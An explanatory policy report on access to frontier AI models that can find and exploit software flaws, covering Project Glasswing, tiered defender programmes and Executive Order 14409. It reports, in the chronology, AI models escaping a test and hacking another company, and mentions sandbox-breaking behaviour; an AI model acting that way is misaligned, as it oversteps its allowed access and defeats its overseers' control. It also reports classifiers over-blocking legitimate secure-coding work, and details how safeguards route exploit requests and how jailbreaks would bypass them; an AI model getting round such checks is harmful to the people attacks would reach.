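# Who should control frontier AI models that can hack: the problem of a few American institutions holding offensive cyber capability

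## What these models can do, who holds them and what has to be decided

In 2026 three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, built AI models that can find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks that use them. These are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They have a strong offensive cyber capability, the ability to find weaknesses in computer systems and use them to break in, whatever the purpose. The companies first offered the models only to organisations that they or the US government had chosen. Most other users of the same software, from small hospitals to foreign governments, had to wait. Companies, officials and researchers now disagree about who should control access to such models, under what rules and with what checks.

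### How a flaw becomes an attack, and a repair

Suppose a company sells a booking program to clinics. A patient logs in and sees her file at a web address that ends in 1041. She changes the number to 1042, and a stranger's file opens. The program checks that she has logged in, but its programmers forgot to add a check that the file is hers. A flaw like this, which someone can use to make software do what its owner did not intend, is called a vulnerability. Until the company learns about it, it is also a zero-day, and no fix exists.

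So far one person has read one file. To take them all, someone must write an exploit, which is working code or a sequence of steps that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. Here, a script of a dozen lines could count up from 1 and save every file that opens. Real targets are usually harder to exploit because operating systems and browsers have several layers of defence. An attacker often has to combine several flaws, each minor on its own, into what security engineers call an exploit chain.

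An honest person who finds the flaw reports it privately to the company, with the script as proof. The company adds the missing check and releases a patch, a corrected version of the program, which every clinic must then install. But anyone can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new, so clinics that delay installing the patch are easier to rob than before.

Attackers and defenders do the same work until nearly the last step. Both have to notice a flaw, such as a missing check, and both want a script that exploits it. Attackers use the script to steal, while defenders use it to prove that the flaw is real and, later, that the repair works. A model often cannot distinguish their requests for the script, so developers who make their models refuse such requests turn away defenders too. Many defenders were meeting high refusal rates by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber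 defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

### The announcement of 7 April 2026

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, in every major operating system and web browser during a few weeks of testing. Under a scheme also called Project Glasswing, the company gave access to eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair important software before comparable models spread.

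*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple search. The Anthropic researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to test the guess. It then wrote either a report with a proof-of-concept exploit or a note that it had found nothing. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, the researchers assigned each copy of the model a different file, starting with those the model had ranked as most likely to contain bugs. A final copy read each report and judged whether the flaw was real and worth attention.

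One result was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used for firewalls. OpenBSD keeps a list of the stretches of data it has sent that the other machine has not yet confirmed. When a confirmation arrives, the code checks where the confirmed stretch ends but not where it begins, so an attacker can give a starting position about 2^31 away from the true one. The 32-bit subtraction then overflows, and the same number passes as both below one limit and above a higher one. The code deletes the only entry in the list and then tries to attach a new entry to it, which crashes the machine. A thousand runs of the search cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen further findings.

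*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less concerned about Mythos Preview's ability to find vulnerabilities than about its ability to turn them into building blocks for an exploit and combine these into complete attacks, which was its greatest concern. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for a way to run code on someone else's machine and had a working exploit by the next morning. Mythos Preview also produced 181 working exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser, while an earlier model, Opus 4.6, produced two in several hundred attempts, although the test setting lacked the browser's outer layers of protection.

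Nobody had trained the model specifically to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching. If they are right, a company cannot easily make a model much better at programming without also making it better at hacking, and any competitor that improves its coding models will end up with the same capability. OpenAI and Google had models of this kind within about half a year. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI also trains special versions for security work, as Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*.

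Most of the April evidence came from Anthropic, which was selling the model. More than 99 per cent of the flaws had no patch yet, so Anthropic withheld the details. For some flaws it published cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that will let outsiders confirm later that it held certain documents in April. The hashes can't show how serious those flaws are. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, provided better evidence by running its own tests. It found Mythos Preview a step up over earlier frontier models and watched it carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to.

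### Who holds such models in December 2026

Anthropic's newest model of this line dates from 9 November. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, including refusals, filters on requests and answers, and monitoring of accounts. Anyone can use Fable, but if a user asks it for an exploit, a filter blocks the request and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The public can therefore already use the same underlying model as Mythos users, and the filter keeps them from using its hacking skill. A jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards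 should prevent, would give them that skill too.

Organisations that want to use Mythos apply to Anthropic's verification programme, though Anthropic's enterprise customers can also use it through a code-scanning product without going through that programme. Since 30 November, verified security teams in the US public sector have been able to use Mythos 5.2 in a section of Amazon's cloud that US citizens operate, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

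OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August after safety tests showed it had critical hacking abilities, then released it about a month later, according to Fadilpašić's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026). On 5 November it added GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for authorised security research. OpenAI rated this version "Critical", the highest level on its own risk scale, and offered it first to selected customers of Daybreak Red, the more permissive of its two vetted tiers, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. But OpenAI's newest general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, also has strong hacking abilities. It completed all twelve runs of the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network attack, EconoTimes reported on 1 December in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

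Google's newest model is Gemini 4 Carbon, described in late October in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026). Vetted defenders get it first, through a scheme for high-priority defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services (Google DeepMind, *Fairwind Program*). Google released the previous model, Gemini 4 Argon, in the same way a month earlier and also gave the US government early access, according to Axadle's *Google Restricts Access to New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*.

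Three agencies in that government matter most. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, received full access to Mythos Preview in June, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was testing the same model by mid-May. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects military networks and spies on foreign ones, has the strongest formal position because of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. Under the order, the NSA's director decides which models pass a classified threshold of cyber capability and so count as covered frontier models. Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before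 other trusted partners get it.

It is unclear how far the NSA has used this position. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency was seeking "access to all the models", but did not confirm that any developer had handed over an unreleased one, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. By then, the White House had completed the voluntary testing framework the order called for, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

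None of the three companies lets outsiders download these models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run them outside the developer's control, so the developer cannot close users' accounts or filter their requests. The White House told developers in August that it would leave open-weight models out of its testing programme, so the programme covers only models whose developers could restrict them anyway.

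### Chronology, March to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 March | Leaked drafts revealed that Anthropic had a model called Mythos. |
| 7 April | Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and offered it to chosen organisations only. |
| 2 June | President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. |
| 12–30 June | A US export order led Anthropic to suspend its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. |
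| July | OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test and hacked another AI company, Axadle reported. |
| August | OpenAI delayed Astra, and the White House completed its testing framework. |
| Early September | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. |
| Around 30 September | AI executives signed a voluntary agreement at the White House; Google launched Gemini 4 Argon a day later. |
| Late October to 9 November | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic launched Gemini 4 Carbon, GPT-6 Cyber and Mythos 5.2. |
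| 30 November to 1 December | Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to US public-sector defenders; news came of GPT-6.2 Astra's British test. |

### Four decisions in dispute

The companies limit who may use the models in two ways. Under restricted release, they offer a model only to organisations that they or others have chosen or approved. Under trusted access, they give vetted users a model with fewer safeguards than the public version. Either way, they hope to secure a defenders' head start, the time between defenders getting a capability and attackers getting a comparable one. This puts organisations without access at a disadvantage. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* pointed to schools, hospitals and utilities, in the United States and abroad, that cannot afford modern defences or that run old systems for which nobody issues patches. Many may move to the cloud services of companies that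 have the models, which would make a handful of firms responsible for even more of the world's security.

Someone then has to choose the users. Anthropic drew up the April list itself while discussing the model with US officials. The June order invites developers to select trusted partners with the government and expressly rules out a mandatory licence. Officials can still influence a list without licensing power. Weeks before the order, the administration was reportedly fighting Anthropic's plan to admit another 70 organisations, according to Just Security. If developers come to need government consent in practice, though no law requires it, the result is de facto licensing. Applicants would also not know the criteria, judging by The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*, which describes the September scramble to become a trusted partner.

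It is harder to say who checks the people making these choices, because so much of the process is secret. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* objects to the classified benchmark and to the NSA director's final say over it. A developer can decline to give the government access but cannot opt out of the designation. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, complained in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that the benchmark is one "you can’t see or contest". The order also gives no one a right they could enforce against the government in court. The testing framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

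Semafor's *View* defends the secrecy. It grants that nobody would accept secret tests for medicines or cars, but argues that the framework mainly gives the government early knowledge of offensive and defensive capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. This is a fair defence of secret tests but a weaker one of secret rules for picking partners, since a hostile state would learn little from those rules. The companies' own choices raise the same difficulty. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over work on large security projects of this kind.

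The last decision is whether other countries are owed a warning about flaws, patches for them, the model itself, a promise that nobody will switch it off, or nothing. A producer state is a country whose firms build frontier models, and a dependent state relies on another country's models. In the spring, European governments found that they were dependent states and asked why a private American company was making decisions that affected their national security. The June order names federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks as beneficiaries, but does not mention allied governments. On the day Trump signed it, Anthropic extended access to Mythos to organisations in more than 15 countries. Ten days later, the export order barred foreign nationals from the company's two newest models.

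There are five positions on these decisions. Anthropic and other developers argue that the company that builds a model should give it first to defenders it has vetted. Those who see the models mainly as a national security issue want the national government to decide who gets them. Advocates of wide access want defenders everywhere to have the models, including defenders that no company or agency has selected. Others want binding law, with independent bodies to check both companies and government. Many in dependent states argue that their countries need guaranteed access or models of their own.

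## The view that developers should choose vetted defenders first

Anthropic and OpenAI hold that the company that builds a model with strong hacking skills should decide who gets it first. They argue that defenders have limited time to prepare before attackers get similar models. In early June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months and could release them without safeguards. Attackers would then have the capability whatever Anthropic did. An attacker can use a flaw on the day he finds it, while a defender must first write a patch and then get every customer to install it. Attackers are therefore ahead if both sides get the model on the same day, but a half-year lead lets defenders repair many of the flaws before anyone else finds them.

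Anthropic decided against releasing Mythos to everyone because neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards that would reliably prevent misuse. Withholding the model from everyone would have kept attackers away from it only until a competitor caught up, and defenders would have gained nothing in the meantime. Anthropic instead chose organisations whose software many others depend on, since one patch from the maker of a widely used operating system protects everyone who installs it, including hospitals that never use Mythos. For most of the organisations that joined in June, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

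The case for having the developer choose the defenders, rather than someone else, is mostly practical. In April, only Anthropic could open, monitor and close Mythos accounts. The executive order that invited developers to choose partners with the government came two months later.

OpenAI works to the same deadline but gives access to more people. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) says that trusted defenders everywhere should have frontier models before attackers use AI at scale. In April, OpenAI had argued in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that access should be broad but should grow with trust, validation and safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses the most sensitive capabilities. OpenAI opened its access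 scheme on 5 February (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026), and by mid-April it was extending the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). Anthropic had admitted about 50 organisations. By admitting more users, OpenAI accepts a higher chance of approving the wrong person so that defenders can fix more flaws.

Both versions of the argument depend on competitors taking that long to catch up and on defenders using the time to fix flaws. Anthropic conceded in June that verifying, reporting and patching flaws had replaced finding them as the bottleneck.

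### Project Glasswing from April to October

The eleven launch partners of Project Glasswing included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The more than 40 other organisations all built or maintained critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for Mythos Preview. It also donated $4 million to open-source security: $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Once the credits were used up, participants would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output, a token being a word or part of one.

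Split equally, the credits would have come to about $2 million per organisation. The thousand-run search of OpenBSD cost under $20,000, so that would pay for roughly a hundred searches of that size. Partners could look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code, and could run penetration tests, which are attacks on a system made with its owner's permission. Anthropic expected partners to share what they learned with one another as far as they could, and promised to publish its own report within 90 days.

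In June Anthropic added about 150 partner organisations based in more than 15 countries. The new group filled gaps in the first, which had few members in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many of the newcomers were companies or nonprofits whose code other organisations run. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model. When it announced the expansion, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. Its 200 or so partners made up at most about one in a thousand of these.

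Anthropic then looked for ways to let people use the model's results without direct access to the model. It explained in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer the model directly. A user who receives only a patch or an alert cannot ask for an exploit. Since 21 August, Anthropic's enterprise customers have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security. They choose the code and receive a list of flaws, each with a type, a severity, a confidence rating and a suggested fix. A person must approve every patch. Security companies are building Mythos into their own products on the same principle. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source maintainers.

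On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with the Cyber Verification Program, a later program that gave vetted security teams looser safeguards on less capable models. By then, partners had reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Two days after the merger, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

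### One model in two versions

Most people could not use Mythos Preview at all, even for work unrelated to security. For its next generation, Anthropic sold one underlying model in two versions, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for chosen organisations. The versions differed in their classifiers, which are automatic filters that block forbidden requests and answers. Fable 5's classifiers blocked dual-use security work, which could help attackers as well as defenders.

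The current pair works the same way. A programmer who asks Fable to reorganise a payroll program gets the full model, but if she asks for an exploit against that program, her request goes to the weaker Opus 4.8. An approved Mythos user can ask the full model for that exploit if their access level covers exploits.

Anthropic filters requests more strictly for models it considers more dangerous. SecurityWeek reported that the company expected the classifiers on Opus 5, another public model, to intervene about 85 per cent less often than those on Fable 5. Anthropic said it had avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks. Users of Opus 5 may search source code for vulnerabilities, but the classifiers block penetration tests, exploits and the scanning of compiled programs without source code. Here too, Opus 4.8 handles the blocked requests. A defender without special access may therefore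 get more security help from a weaker model than from the best one on sale.

The split lets the public use most of what the model can do and lets Anthropic sell it widely. However, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the safeguards on its public models as conservative and says they block most cyber work, including some secure coding that they should allow. Fried's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar division in September, when it planned to release Astra broadly but give only a limited group of testers access to its full hacking ability.

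### A hospital applies to Anthropic

Since October, organisations that need more than the public models allow have applied to the Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers. The table gives the program's terms as of early December, taken from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reported the Opus 5.5 test results in the last row.

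| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Penetration tests and exploit development | Tests of critical systems such as power grids and flight software |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
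| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |
| Simulated attacks completed | 4 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 67.6 per cent |

Suppose a regional hospital has a four-person security team. The hospital bought its patient-records program from a vendor and wrote a few smaller programs itself. The team can already use a public model to review the hospital's own code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts. Then a nurse opens an infected attachment, and the team wants the model to work out what the malicious program does. A classifier may block that request, so the hospital applies for Defense Access.

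Anthropic first checks who is applying. An administrator sends one application for the whole hospital, with its legal name, address and registration number, proves her identity with a photo ID and describes the team's work. She must also confirm that staff log in with a second factor besides the password and that the hospital replaces its API keys, the codes its software uses to reach the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December, the login must resist phishing and long-lived keys are no longer allowed. These rules protect Anthropic as much as the hospital, because a thief with the team's login would get the team's permissions.

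The hospital's location matters too. The October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists no barred countries, but the company considers the legal environment and the risks that someone diverts the capability to another use or compels the applicant to share its access. Even a hospital with a highly competent team could fail on the last point if its government can force it to hand over an account. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

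If Anthropic approves the application, the contract lets the team work on the hospital's own code, products and infrastructure. The team may not offer the service to the clinic next door without a separate approval. In every tier, Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data, physical damage, extortion, election interference and attacks that knock a service offline. To enforce this, it keeps data from the team's sessions, and by default people can review what the automatic monitors flag. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

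Data retention may be awkward for a hospital, whose security logs can contain patients' details. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud systems they control, but this option was not generally available in early December. Some customers with an existing exemption can avoid retention altogether.

The filters remain after approval, but they are looser. Anthropic tested them with CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges in which a model has to plan and carry out a cyber operation in several stages. Opus 5.5 attempted each challenge five times at each setting. Without special access, the filters stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they stopped 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. A dishonest employee at the hospital would thus face strong but imperfect filters. Honest employees would care more about how often the filters block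 legitimate work. The test doesn't measure this, but Anthropic warns approved users that it may still happen.

A few months later the hospital wants the model to try to break into its network, as a criminal would. This needs Red Team Access, which requires much more evidence. An in-house team must prove that the organisation has a serious security programme, for example with a recognised certificate or a scheme that pays people who report flaws. As an operator of critical infrastructure, the hospital could point to its sector's security obligations instead, but it would also need its sector registry listing. It must also show that its testers are qualified, through professional certificates, published work or a redacted report of an earlier test. Finally, it must run background checks, use devices it controls and limit outgoing network traffic.

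A team of four that spends its days on alerts and passwords will probably not have all this. The hospital keeps Defense Access and can hire a testing firm. The firm applies in its own name and needs a second approval to work for customers. Its staff then operate the model and send the hospital a report, so the hospital never has to write a prompt.

The filters restrict the testing firm very little. In the CyScenarioBench test, Opus 5.5 with Red Team Access was never blocked and completed 34 of 50 attempts, or 68 per cent, about the same as the 67.6 per cent it achieves with no safeguards. Anthropic still blocks the most destructive actions, such as deploying ransomware. Otherwise it relies on its vetting to approve only honest firms, and on monitoring and the contract if the vetting fails.

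The hospital cannot get Specialized Access, because running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify. Applicants must show that they are authorized to test systems of this importance and name the work they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government. The old Glasswing members moved into this tier and kept the models they already had without a new review.

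None of the three tiers would let the hospital repair a flaw in the records program it bought. The hospital can report the flaw, but only the vendor can change the code. Claude Security does not help either, because customers can scan only code they own. For this program, the hospital's safety depends on whether the vendor has access, which is the reason Anthropic gives for starting with vendors.

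### How OpenAI and Google do it

Trusted Access for Cyber is now the set of rules behind Daybreak, OpenAI's wider programme for defenders. In May, in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), OpenAI showed how its models' answers depend on the user's access. When a user asked for a working exploit for a published flaw in a common website-building tool, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions. For a verified defender, the same model wrote the exploit and a practice server to try it on, but refused a request for an attack on a live website. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for specialised work, built that attack, which it tried out on a test service.

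OpenAI reorganised these levels in August. Daybreak Blue, which it recommends for most defenders, gives them the general model without the outer filters that screen security requests. The model still refuses many dangerous requests because OpenAI trained it to, so for Daybreak Red OpenAI trains separate models that refuse less. Anthropic instead adjusts the safeguards on its existing models. At both companies, the large change comes between the defensive and the offensive tier. OpenAI tested its models on a set of advanced requests, such as ones for exploit chains and ways around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model at the time, fulfilled 1.5 per cent with ordinary access and 2.0 per cent with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber fulfilled 95.0 per cent with Daybreak Red.

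The restricted models have also become more capable than the public ones. OpenAI intended the May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse fewer hacking tasks than GPT-5.5, not to be much better at them. The full version, introduced in June in *Daybreak* (2026), turned 39.5 per cent of the known vulnerabilities in a test called ExploitGym into working exploits, against 25.95 per cent for GPT-5.5. Its latest successor, GPT-6 Cyber, outperforms GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. In May, defenders outside the top tier lacked permission for some work, and by November they also lacked the best tool for the work they were allowed to do.

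OpenAI checks identities, requires legal assurances and monitors accounts. Since September, individual members have needed a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. IBTimes Australia reports that, for GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also checks whether the model's behaviour fits the user's authorisation. By default, API requests to that model must come from approved networks. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes training the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. Under terms that OpenAI published in the summer, which resemble Anthropic's, customers may test only systems that they own or have permission to test, and may not resell access. A purchase does not guarantee access to the specialised models.

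The hospital could apply for Daybreak Blue itself, or its security provider could use the models on its behalf. OpenAI's partners include Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco, and their customers do not get access through them, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for poorer organisations, according to its announcement, *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. It is also running a pilot with an American information-sharing centre whose members include public hospitals. The pilot starts with water systems and public-sector defenders, but OpenAI has not said how many it will include, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026).

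Google's nearest equivalent, the Fairwind Program, counts healthcare providers among its priorities, so the hospital would at least be in a favoured sector.

### The private choice of whom to defend

The main objection is that a private company decides whose systems to defend first and makes money from doing so. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which were on Anthropic's April list, also sell its models through their cloud services. Several others on the list, including Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products. A smaller competitor without Mythos had to explain to its customers why it could not use the model to search their systems. This is a problem even if nobody acted in bad faith, because a choice made for security reasons still moved business towards the chosen companies.

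Developers now publish criteria for applicants, but these leave room for judgement. One of OpenAI's criteria is an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which will usually favour a well-known firm over a hospital. Anthropic lets refused applicants try again after seven days, but its published rules mention no appeal to anyone outside the company.

The companies also have much to gain. Anthropic filed confidentially to go public shortly before the June expansion, after a funding round that valued it at close to $1 trillion, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic Boosts Project Glasswing To 150 Organizations In 15 Countries*. Its April offer contained 25 times as much credit for its own products as cash. OpenAI's $1 billion is also credit for its own products, and the company wants customers to use it within six months. A water utility that has rebuilt its security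 work around Daybreak by then will have a strong reason to keep paying for it.

Anthropic replies that somebody had to choose quickly, and that it chose by how many people an attack could harm. It presents the small group as a beginning. It has since opened applications to any security team, offers open-source projects free scans and wants to release Mythos-level capabilities to everyone once its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI goes further, saying that such capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few". Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services* reported that on 27 August OpenAI and more than 100 other technology and security companies published an open letter urging frontier developers to provide responsible access, especially for critical infrastructure. The letter shows that the industry wants wider access,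 but many of the signatories would profit from that access.

The reply deals fairly well with the concern about money. Anthropic gave up sales when it held Mythos Preview back, and a subsidy can protect a water utility even if it also wins a customer. The reply is weaker on who makes the choice. Harm to 100 million people is a sensible criterion, but Anthropic made the estimates itself, and outsiders cannot check whether it treated two similar applicants alike. Wider access reduces the problem without removing it. OpenAI had approved about 2,000 organisations and workspaces by September, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of defenders in Anthropic's estimate.

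Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might take over decisions about access. As of December, it still decides on Defense and Red Team Access itself. It works with the US government on Specialized Access, which has the fewest restrictions, so a power company outside the US that wants this access has to satisfy American officials as well as an American company.

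## The view that the national government should decide

Those who see these models mainly as a matter of national security want the government to do more than advise a company on which customers to serve, because of what the models can do. The House Republican Policy Committee warns in its summary of the June executive order that frontier models can carry out complex cyber operations with minimal human input. Governments control who may buy missiles because of the damage missiles do, whatever their makers intended. By the same reasoning, a model that can break into a power company's network would count as a weapon, even if most customers use it to maintain payroll software.

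A company also knows too little about the people who apply. Suppose a foreign telephone company asks for Mythos. Anthropic can check its registration number, its administrator's photo ID and its testers' certificates, but these checks would not reveal whether the head of its security team secretly works for a hostile intelligence service. The NSA might know, because it intercepts foreign communications, but it could not always tell Anthropic why an applicant should be refused without revealing how it found out. Anthropic can also only estimate when a Chinese laboratory will have a comparable model, while an intelligence agency can try to find out.

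Accountability is another reason for the national government to decide. If an approved user attacks a hospital abroad with a model, that country's government will complain to Washington. Anthropic can close the account and pay damages, but only a state can prosecute the attacker, negotiate with the other government or order public agencies to repair their systems. Voters can also remove a government but not a company's board, although they will struggle to judge decisions that the government keeps secret.

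Inside the Trump administration, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pushed for officials to give security more weight when evaluating models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The resulting order is a mild version of the position. Officials may test a model early and help choose its first users, but the developer still decides whether to release it.

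### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The first half of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, deals with the government's own defences. Officials had 30 days to prioritise protecting military and intelligence systems, and CISA had 30 days to issue binding directives for civilian agencies. The second half sets out what happens to a new model.

A developer whose new model writes exploits much better than its last one can ask the government, while the model is still under development, whether it counts as a covered frontier model. Officials then run a classified benchmark, a set of tests whose contents and pass mark are secret. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop it. The NSA's director decides after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and Pentagon officials. Officials share their assessments with developers and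 researchers "as appropriate", so the company has no right to its model's results.

If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government can choose together. The order sets no date for public release. For example, the government might get the model on 1 February, and the first software vendors and power companies might get it on 3 March. If the developer doesn't release it to the public until 1 June, the government will have had access four months before the public.

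The government must protect the model while holding it. The order calls for confidentiality, precautions against dishonest insiders, and requirements on "use", but does not specify which uses those requirements cover. It neither permits nor forbids the NSA to try the model on a foreign network during those 30 days.

Designation places no duty on the developer. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. But this limit applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves all the powers that agencies hold under other laws. Those powers include export control, which the government used against Anthropic's newest models ten days later.

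The order also created a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. When several organisations search the same program with similar models, they find many of the same flaws, so a volunteer maintainer may receive the same report five times. Under the order, the Treasury coordinates the searches, checks the findings and decides which repairs come first, working with any companies that want to take part and consulting the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The deadline was 2 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

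The administration announced the clearinghouse that month as Gold Eagle, with support from the Pentagon and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. It takes in vulnerability reports, validates them, removes duplicates and passes them on through VINCE, a disclosure platform at Carnegie Mellon University, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Software vendors, system operators and federal agencies receive the validated information. Anthropic agreed to join, according to The Next Web's *The White House’s Gold Eagle wants to patch cyber flaws*. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) called the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

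### From ninety days to thirty

Before April the administration had a hands-off policy on AI. Mythos threw that policy into disarray, Hindustan Times reported, because the model gave a private company a tool that could attack the government's own networks. Officials argued for months over what to do, and by May they had a draft order.

That draft asked developers to submit covered models voluntarily up to 90 days before public release, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Industry representatives replied that this would delay their products. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed the signing after it had already invited leading AI executives. President Trump rejected the draft on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly because his former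 AI adviser David Sacks had raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Sacks has warned that an overzealous testing process could hold back innovation, whoever runs it.

Twelve days later Trump signed a version with a 30-day window and few other changes. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the text nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on 22 May. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) noted one small addition, that the Commerce Secretary would act through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's standards agency.

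The cut from 90 days to 30 may be smaller than it looks, because the two periods end at different points. According to EDUCAUSE, the draft's 90 days ended at public release, while the signed order's 30 days end at release to trusted partners. If a developer gives its partners a model two months before the public, the government could still get it 90 days before public release. The government loses two months if partners and the public get the model at the same time.

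Industry had a fair point about delay, which also hurts defenders. While only the government has a model, software vendors cannot use it to find and patch flaws in their products. If competitors need six months to catch up, 30 days of exclusive government access uses up a sixth of the defenders' head start, and 90 days uses up half.

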